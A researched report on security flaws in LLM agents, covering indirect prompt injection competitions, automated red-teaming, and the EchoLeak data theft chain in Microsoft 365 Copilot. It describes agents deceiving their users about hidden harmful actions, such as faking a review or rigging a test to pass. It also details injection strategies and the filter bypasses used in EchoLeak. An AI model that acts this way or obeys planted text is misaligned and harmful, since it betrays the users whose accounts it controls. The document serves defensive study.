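# Vulnerabilities of LLM agents: input manipulation, information extraction, bias exploitation and resource exhaustion

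## LLM agents and the four categories of vulnerability

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop: it reads inputs, calls tools, and uses the results to choose its next action. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and handle mail. An agent acts with its user's permissions, but much of what it reads comes from strangers, who can influence what it does with those permissions. Attacks on agents are often sorted into four categories: input manipulation, information extraction, bias exploitation and resource exhaustion.

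### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an LLM agent takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes how the model predicts $x_{n+1}$ from $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, adds it to the sequence, and uses the longer sequence to predict $x_{n+2}$. The model can write a whole letter by repeating this step.

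A language model only produces text, so it cannot send an email by itself. The developer therefore wraps it in a program that scans its output for tool calls, which are pieces of text that name a tool and its inputs in an agreed format. When the program finds a tool call, it runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text so far and runs the model again.

An email assistant, for example, can read its user's messages and send replies. Suppose the user asks it to deal with the morning's mail. The model's input starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, followed by the user's request. The model outputs a call to the mailbox tool, and the program fetches twelve new messages using the user's login and appends their text to the input. The model then outputs a call to the sending tool with an address and a draft, and the program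 sends the draft and appends a confirmation. This loop repeats until the model outputs ordinary prose with no tool call, which the program shows to the user before stopping.

The context window is the single sequence of text the model reads at each step, holding instructions, user messages, tool results and retrieved memory. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, defines the window's maximum length as the number of tokens available for one run of the model, input and output together. Agents fill the window quickly because one request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt includes the messages and tool calls from earlier requests. He (2026) notes in *Context engineering* that the model's own reasoning also accumulates there. If a stranger's email enters the window at the third step, the model therefore still reads it at the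 fortieth, unless the program has trimmed it.

Many agents also have long-term memory, a store outside the context window from which the program later retrieves notes. Suppose the assistant reads text from a stranger in March saying that a supplier has changed its bank details, and saves that as a note. When the program puts the note back into the context window in June, the note may not show that the claim came from a stranger.

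These vulnerabilities matter because the assistant is connected to the user's accounts and sends email under the user's name. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got two commercial web agents, MultiOn and Anthropic's Computer Use, to send phishing emails to the user's contacts from the user's logged-in account.

Li and colleagues sort the places where an attacker can get text into an agent into its environment, its memory and its external tools. The mail assistant has all of these, plus the data that shaped the model in the first place:

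| What the assistant relies on | Outsiders who can write to it |
| --- | --- |
| System prompt | Nobody, if the developer's own systems are secure |
| User's request | Nobody directly, though the user may paste in a stranger's text |
| Emails, attachments, invitations | Anyone who has the address |
| Long-term memory | Anyone whose text the assistant once saved |
| Results from other tools | Whoever runs those tools, or has broken into them |
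| The model's training data | Anyone who publishes text that the developer later collects |

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Developers label the text with role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how these tags divide the sequence into system instructions, user messages, the model's reasoning, its answers and tool output. System instructions take priority over user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence. Whether the model follows them depends on its training, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

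Older systems had a version of this problem and solved it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts how a new standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by specifying in advance which part is data, so the database engine can never execute that part.

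Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call prompt injection similar to SQL injection. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. David C argues that a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference, whereas inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". On this view, a better model is the confused deputy, a privileged component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. The stranger who writes to the mail assistant has no right to send mail from the user's account, but the assistant does, so the stranger only needs to steer it.

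Ye and colleagues tested for this confusion in the models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which tag was present. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then labelled messages written by real users as tool output. If the tags had determined how the models represented the text, the classifier would have scored it close to 0% for "user". The scores were between 76% and 88% across four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), so text that sounded like a user's was still represented as a user's despite its label.

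Ye and colleagues hid a fixed command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the wording around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% where the command scored lowest for "user" to 70% where it scored highest. The wording could also affect success in other ways, but the score still predicted success after the researchers accounted for which role the surrounding text claimed. They tested four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

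Training does help. In a separate test by the same team, a simple faked user command succeeded in 0–2% of attacks on every model except the small gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding text imitating the model's own reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that models have mostly memorised what known attacks look like, which would explain why people who keep trying new approaches still succeed against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

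There is disagreement about whether the problem can be solved. Ye and colleagues treat it as a fault in how current models represent roles, and ask what design or training would separate those roles cleanly. David C expects that the problem may never go away entirely, and recommends limiting what a model can do while it reads untrusted text. David C also cites a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The mail assistant breaks this rule by design, because it can send mail while reading strangers' messages.

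### Attackers and how their success is counted

A vulnerability is a property of a system that lets someone get a result they have no right to. An attack is an attempt to use a vulnerability. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. For the mail assistant, a threat model might describe a stranger who has the address, can send any number of messages, cannot see what the assistant does with them, and wants a copy of the firm's correspondence with its bank.

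Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between attackers with query access and attackers with resource control. An attacker with query access is a user who types to the model. An attacker with resource control never interacts with the system directly and only changes a document, web page or message that the model will later read. Attackers who are users usually target the developer or a third party, while outsiders who plant text often target the user.

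Prompt injection is input that a model follows as an instruction even though whoever wrote it has no authority to instruct the model. It is direct when the user types it, for instance to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent fetches. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. Criminals now use indirect injection in phishing emails. Mascellino reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) that Barracuda, a security company, had found messages built to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

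A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules, such as a rule against helping with weapons. Some jailbreaks are also direct prompt injections, because they imitate a source with more authority. Others persuade the model, or disguise the request in a code or a role-play.

Researchers measure attacks by the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

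$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 2\%$, a single email will probably fail, but fifty emails give a 64% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores a message once will probably ignore an exact copy. These figures are therefore only a guide to how fast the chance of success can grow when sending more emails costs almost nothing.

Small experiments can overstate how often an attack succeeds. Li and colleagues report that a web agent handed over stored credit card details in 10 out of 10 trials when a post on Reddit led it to their fake shop, and in 0 out of 10 when they gave it the shop's address directly. The difference is too large to be luck, but the 100% rate is less certain, since an attack that works three times in four would still succeed in all ten trials about 6% of the time. The agents in that study are also long out of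 date, and the owners of one of them, MultiOn, had disabled it before the team began recording success rates. Newer agents are still vulnerable. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The cases included an attack on Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and one that used poisoned memory.

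### The four categories

Input manipulation means changing an agent's behaviour through the text, images or files it reads. For example, a supplier might send a firm's email assistant an invoice containing white text on a white background that tells the assistant to reply that the firm has approved payment. This is indirect prompt injection, the best-known form of input manipulation.

Information extraction means obtaining data the attacker isn't allowed to see, from training data, memory, connected accounts or the system prompt. For example, a stranger writes to an assistant asking it to "confirm the figures we discussed" and receives figures from someone else's correspondence. Attackers can sometimes get hidden data just by asking for it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for certain models and datasets.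 Moving the data out of the system to the attacker is a further step, called exfiltration, which is easy if the assistant can send email.

Bias exploitation means steering an agent by using a systematic preference it already has or one planted through its training data. Suppose a user asks the assistant to choose between five quotes, and the model tends to favour whichever comes first. If the mailbox lists the newest message at the top, a supplier that knows about this preference can send its quote last so that it appears first. The message contains no instruction or false statement, so a filter that looks for commands would not flag it. An attacker can also create a preference through data poisoning, which means adding material to the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger is called a backdoor.

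Resource exhaustion means using up computing time, tokens, storage or money so that the agent slows, stops or becomes too costly. Someone could send the mail assistant ten thousand messages, or one message that keeps it working. Vassilev and colleagues note that the text for the second method can be short, because it need only start a loop. The context window makes long loops expensive. If each round adds $t$ tokens and the model rereads the whole sequence every time, $n$ rounds require it to read

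$$t(1+2+\cdots+n) = \frac{t\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 1,000 tokens a round, ten rounds come to 55,000 tokens and a hundred rounds to about five million. (Providers often charge less for text they have already processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the count.)

Computer security has long divided harm into damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) applies this division to LLMs. Confidentiality means that only authorised people get the information, integrity means that what passes between user and model stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. Information extraction damages confidentiality, and resource exhaustion damages availability. Bias exploitation mostly damages integrity, since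 the user gets a choice that serves someone else. Input manipulation can damage any of the three, depending on what the planted text asks for. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because a user who gets forbidden help from a model may leave its data and service unharmed. Vassilev and colleagues add a separate class for them, called misuse.

The four categories are awkward partly because their names describe different kinds of things. Input manipulation is a way into the agent, information extraction is the attacker's goal, bias exploitation refers to the weakness that lets the attack work, and resource exhaustion is the effect on the victim. A single malicious email can therefore belong to several categories.

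Surveys have listed these kinds of attack side by side since about 2023, under varying names. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy*, reviewed 281 papers. They classed data poisoning, backdoors and training data extraction as weaknesses of the model itself, and grouped prompt injection with attacks on the surrounding software. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models in 6G security*, came closer to the four categories used here. They gave extraction its own heading and grouped denial of service, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking under another. Their heading "bias and unfair exploitation" mainly covered stereotyping, discrimination and misinformation that a model picks up from skewed training data, with little about attackers who use the bias on purpose.

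## Input manipulation: a public competition to hijack agents through the data they read

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, offered the public $40,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents. For three weeks, 464 people tried to slip commands into the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads while it works for somebody else. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results.

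Some of the companies whose models were tested helped to organise the competition. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, Meta helped to develop the scenarios, and both have staff who co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's models performed best. This result is less suspicious because Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, so the attackers did not know which models they were attacking.

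### Harming users without their noticing

Each of the 41 scenarios starts with an ordinary request. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The inbox contains a fake marketing message, and the participant writes part of its text. To win, the participant must get the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

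Eighteen scenarios involve tool calling, for example in shopping, health care or home automation. Fifteen involve coding agents, and in the other eight the agent uses a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. The harmful action is always close to what the agent is already doing. For example, a shopping assistant posts a one-star review instead of the five-star review its user wanted, then tells the user it posted the five-star one. A coding agent edits a test so that it always passes, and says the edit makes the test more stable.

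Earlier security benchmarks for agents did not require attackers to hide what they did. Dziemian and colleagues added concealment as a second goal because users mostly read only the agent's final reply. Most agent programs also show a log of tool calls, but the logs are usually too long for anyone to check.

Two judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. The first was a program that compared the agent's actions with the harmful action the attacker wanted. The second was a language model that scored the agent's reply out of ten, using criteria such as whether the reply avoided mentioning the planted text or gave a believable excuse. An attack generally had to satisfy both judges, but seven scenarios used only the first and two used only the second. In one failed attack, a fake note from a developer on a shopping page told the agent to buy three packs of coffee when the user had asked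 for one. The agent bought one. The second judge passed the attack because the reply contained nothing suspicious, but the first judge found no harmful action.

The participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Gray Swan also asked for the developers' extra filters to be off. But each attack had only one turn, so participants couldn't reply to the agent and push further. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since a better attacker with the same access could raise the rates, as OpenAI later showed.

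### Success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of about 19,600. Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. OpenAI's models were also fairly resistant, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%. These rates exclude four scenarios that Gray Swan used only in a pilot round.

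Even the best result looks weaker when counted by scenario. The 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 represents about 60 successful attacks, which covered 13 of the 37 remaining scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The rates also leave out most of the harmful actions that users might have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also satisfied the second judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 that share was only 24%, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. When the reply failed the second judge, the user had some chance of spotting the problem from it, although that may not help much once the agent has deleted a file or sent a payment.

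The success rates are calculated over every attack that participants tried, including those they looked at but never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 13% succeeded. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the rates partly reflect how those people like to work. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the rates, because most models faced a similar number of people (130 to 160).

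More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on that test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

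Attacks succeeded most often in tool calling, at 4.82%, followed by computer use at 3.13% and coding at 2.51%. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools, while some of the tool-calling scenarios used a language model to simulate the tools' output. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios therefore looked more like the examples developers use in safety training. If so, part of the gap comes from how they built the tests and is weak evidence of which kind of agent is safer in practice.

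### Which strategies worked

The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with an average of four strategies per attempt. Text imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Telling the agent to stop thinking about safety reached 4.1%. Promising rewards or threatening punishment reached 4.0%, as did fake delimiters, which imitate the markers between parts of the context window. The success of fake reasoning and fake delimiters fits what Ye and colleagues found in studying role tags, that models often identify the speaker by how the text sounds.

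But the differences between strategies were small. Twenty-four of the 27 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The other three were redefining words so that a harmful action sounds harmless (1.9%), switching languages (1.9%) and emotional appeals (1.6%). The best strategy was less than three times as successful as the worst, while attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. The comparison is rough because one attempt could combine several strategies and participants chose where to use them.

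Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, to be fair to models that don't have one. Fake reasoning may work differently on a model that produces its own reasoning, but the competition's results can't show whether it does.

Some attacks worked on different targets with hardly any rewriting. One participant wrote a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation and presented the planted commands as the simulation's control panel. Near-identical versions of it account for 63 successful attacks in the researchers' sample, across 21 scenarios and nine models.

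### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between models by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25–64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

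This is useful to an attacker, who often can't tell which model a company's assistant runs on. An attack that beats the most resistant model has a good chance of working on the company's model too. The researchers suggest that such attacks exploit something basic in how models follow instructions. A more mundane explanation is that the most skilled participants wrote them, and may have refined them on easier models first.

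Many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them, even against the same model. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

Newer models did better, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the older ones. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16% of the collected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The collection includes 344 attacks that participants developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

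### The 2025 challenge

Gray Swan had run a larger competition a year earlier, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that over 62,000 succeeded. Participants could use direct or indirect prompt injection. Indirect injection had a much higher success rate, at 27.1% against 5.7% for direct injection. For getting an agent to take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

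The difference between 27.1% in 2025 and 0.5–8.5% in 2026 doesn't show that agents became much safer, because the 2025 percentages divide successes by user sessions, not by attempts. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives 3.4% for 2025 and 3.2% for 2026. Those rates aren't comparable either, because the 2025 total includes direct attacks and the 2026 attackers also had to hide what they did.

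The number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded gives some evidence of progress. In 2025 every model failed in every scenario, whereas the newer Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of 37. But attackers made about four times as many attempts per model in 2025, so the newer models faced an easier test.

Better evidence comes from reusing the same pool of attacks. Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 successful attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, and in 2025 ten attempts were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario. In Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 14.8% of the time, or 21.7% when the model reasoned before acting. Those tests used 19 of the benchmark's indirect scenarios, with some grading errors corrected. By July Anthropic had stopped using the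 benchmark because, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark no longer showed much difference between them.

### How success grows with attempts

Anthropic's February figures allow a test of $1-(1-p)^k$, the formula for at least one success in $k$ independent attempts. In computer use, with reasoning on and extra safeguards off, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt. With 200 attempts the formula gives

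$$1-(1-0.178)^{200} \approx 1-10^{-17},$$

which is certainty for any practical purpose. The measured figure was 78.6%.

Other results from the two system cards show the same overshoot. All of these are for models with reasoning on and extra safeguards off, and the attacker was Shade, an automated tool made by Gray Swan:

| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Formula |
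| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% | about 100% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 18.3% | 70.0% | about 100% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 7.1% | 66% |

The formula fails because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario and never in another. The average success rate is 25%, so the formula gives a 99.7% success rate after 20 attempts. The actual rate would be about 50%, because the attacker will almost certainly break the first scenario and never break the second.

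More generally, let $p_i$ be the success rate in scenario $i$ and $\bar p$ the average over $n$ scenarios. The expected share of scenarios that fall within $k$ independent attempts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

As $k$ grows, the left side approaches the share of scenarios in which the attack can work at all, and the right side approaches 100% if the attack can work in at least one scenario.

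The Opus 4.6 result looks like a case of this. The July system card describes a computer-use test with 14 scenarios, and every February result for 200 attempts is a multiple of 1/14, so 78.6% is almost certainly 11 out of 14. In each of the other three scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. Shade's attempts are also not independent, because it learns from its failures. This learning should raise the measured figure, but the differences between scenarios must have outweighed it.

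The average rate is therefore a poor guide for an attacker. Opus 5's 0.54% corresponds to 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in a single scenario. The success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen. The average understates the risk to a company whose agent works in a situation like the vulnerable one.

### Training models to resist

Gray Swan has since built a second benchmark, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work on many models. Opus 5 did best of the models in its system card, with attacks succeeding 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If anything, the setup favoured the other developers' models, because Anthropic tested them through public services that may include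 extra safeguards and tested its own models without such safeguards. Anthropic describes another of its models, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust so far on this benchmark.

A good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on another, even among one company's models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 2.6% on Gray Swan's benchmark, better than Sonnet 5's 5.9%. In Anthropic's own browser test, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5.

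OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trains its models against an automated attacker. GPT-Red is a language model that writes prompt injections, sees how the target responds and tries again. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they could not earn this reward by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used those attacks in training GPT-5.6, and says that this did not harm the model's general abilities or make it start refusing legitimate requests.

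GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the people in the Gray Swan competition. On OpenAI's copy of the competition, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human attackers. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made, which limits the comparison. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

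The training has made the models much more resistant to the kinds of attacks GPT-Red writes. One type of fake reasoning, typed directly by the user, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480.

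How far this carries over to other attackers is less clear. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results for each. They look quite different beside the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published:

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, average success | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
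| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The models rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The gaps in OpenAI's test are small and may not mean much, but the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded more than twice as often on Luna as on Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also did hardly any better on that benchmark than GPT-5.5, which was at 20.8%, although GPT-5.5 had also trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red. Most likely, models learn to resist the attacks they train on and similar ones, but people still write other kinds. GPT-6 Astra's 99.79% was also measured against GPT-Red's attacks, so it leaves open how well the model resists those other kinds.

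### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test replays known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence after the defender has settled on it and changes the attack until something works. Nasr and colleagues argued for adaptive testing in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where they broke defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

Anthropic's computer-use tests show that attack success rates depend on the strength of the attacker as well as on the model. An earlier version of Shade had no successful attacks against Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, in 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger version, which reached the 17.8% and 78.6% success rates discussed above against the same model.

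No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as a possible solution, but noted that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that there may never be a complete one. The result is strong, and a large improvement on the model without safeguards, which failed in 11 of the scenarios with reasoning on. Even taken at face value, it is compatible with a failure rate of about 2% in similar scenarios, because at that rate 129 clean results would still happen about one time in 20. It also covers only ten attempts per scenario. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger ran a targeted test that succeeded where a commissioned test had scored zero.

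Adaptive tests, by contrast, can make an agent look more vulnerable than it is in use. Shade trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. As Anthropic points out, real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and repeated failures may lead to their detection. GPT-Red's success with the vending machine suggests that a description of the system and a good simulation can make up for some of these disadvantages. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone won't be enough, and recommend building agents so that untrusted text cannot decide which actions they take.

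## Input manipulation used to steal data: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, found that a stranger could steal some of that material by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft has since fixed it, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it against a customer. The researchers published how they got past each of Copilot's protections, so the case shows in unusual detail how such defences fail.

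### How a stranger's email reached Copilot

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's data and puts the relevant passages in the model's context window. According to the discoverers' account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees can query Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so a stranger's text could end up in the same context window as confidential files.

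An email in the mailbox does nothing until Copilot retrieves it. Search systems of this kind usually convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. They compare a passage $a$ with a question $b$ by the cosine similarity

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system retrieves the passages that score highest. (The details of Copilot's search are not public, and Ravia assumes this design for simplicity.)

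Copilot would therefore retrieve an email about one subject only when the employee asked about that subject. The researchers got around this with one long email that the system would split into passages. Each passage opened as a guide to a different office topic, such as onboarding new staff or taking leave, and then repeated the same instructions. They had also considered scattering stray characters through the text, which would change its embedding but leave it readable to a language model. In one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". They didn't use this method because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used.

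Aim described EchoLeak as a "zero-click" attack. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans mail in the background, but in Ravia's account, Copilot reads the email only when the employee asks about a matching topic. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public information, also assumes a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally.

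### How the data got out

Microsoft had put a classifier in front of the model to catch prompt injections. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, so the message read like an ordinary office request. Ravia adds that real examples of prompt injection are scarce, which makes such classifiers hard to train.

The attacker then needed a way to get the data out, because Copilot had no tool for sending email. But Copilot could format its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary characters for headings, links and images. The email contained instructions for the model to write a link to the attacker's server and put the most sensitive information it could find at the end of the address. If the employee clicked the link, the server would record the address, including the stolen data.

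Copilot was supposed to strip external links from its answers, but Microsoft's filter recognised only the most common Markdown syntax for links. The researchers used another syntax, which gave them an attack that needed one click from the user.

They removed the need for a click by replacing the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically. The filter had the same gap for images. But a third protection, the content security policy, lists the sites from which a page may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

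The researchers then searched the permitted sites for one that would relay a request to the attacker's server. A SharePoint feature could do this, but only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address it received, without requiring the employee to accept anything. The browser was allowed to contact Teams, and Teams passed the data to the attacker's server.

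The employee would have had little reason to suspect anything. Copilot normally names the documents it has used, but the email contained an instruction telling its recipient not to mention the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it. Reddy and Gujral say that the attack would have looked like a broken link or image.

Two of these failures were ordinary web bugs that had little to do with AI. The link filter missed a documented notation, and the list of trusted sites included one that would fetch any address. They mattered here because a stranger could use an email to control what the model wrote. Layers of protection are most useful when an attacker cannot study them one at a time, and Aim's researchers had spent about three months analyzing Copilot.

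The attack could reach anything in the context window, including the earlier conversation, the retrieved documents, and the names of the user and organisation. It could not reach other material the employee had access to unless the employee's question had brought it into the context window. An attacker could also extract only as much data as fits in a web address.

### The fix and the search for victims

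Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman reports that Microsoft first tried to fix it in April, then found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a fix. He said it took this long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft made the fix centrally, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes the overlooked kinds of links and images from incoming external content.

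Microsoft published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the entry, which describes the flaw as an AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both scores are for an easy attack that needs no privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also counted harm beyond the vulnerable component and some risk to data integrity.

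Aim has given two different answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If the second answer is right, a company could have blocked the attack, but its employees would have lost Copilot's help with mail from customers and suppliers.

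Everyone who has commented on exploitation says there was none, or none they knew of. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the issue before it affected customers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also ruled out use in the wild in its disclosure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025. All three statements probably rest on Microsoft's word, since CISA made its entry three days after publication and may have had little else to go on. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but it didn't explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked.

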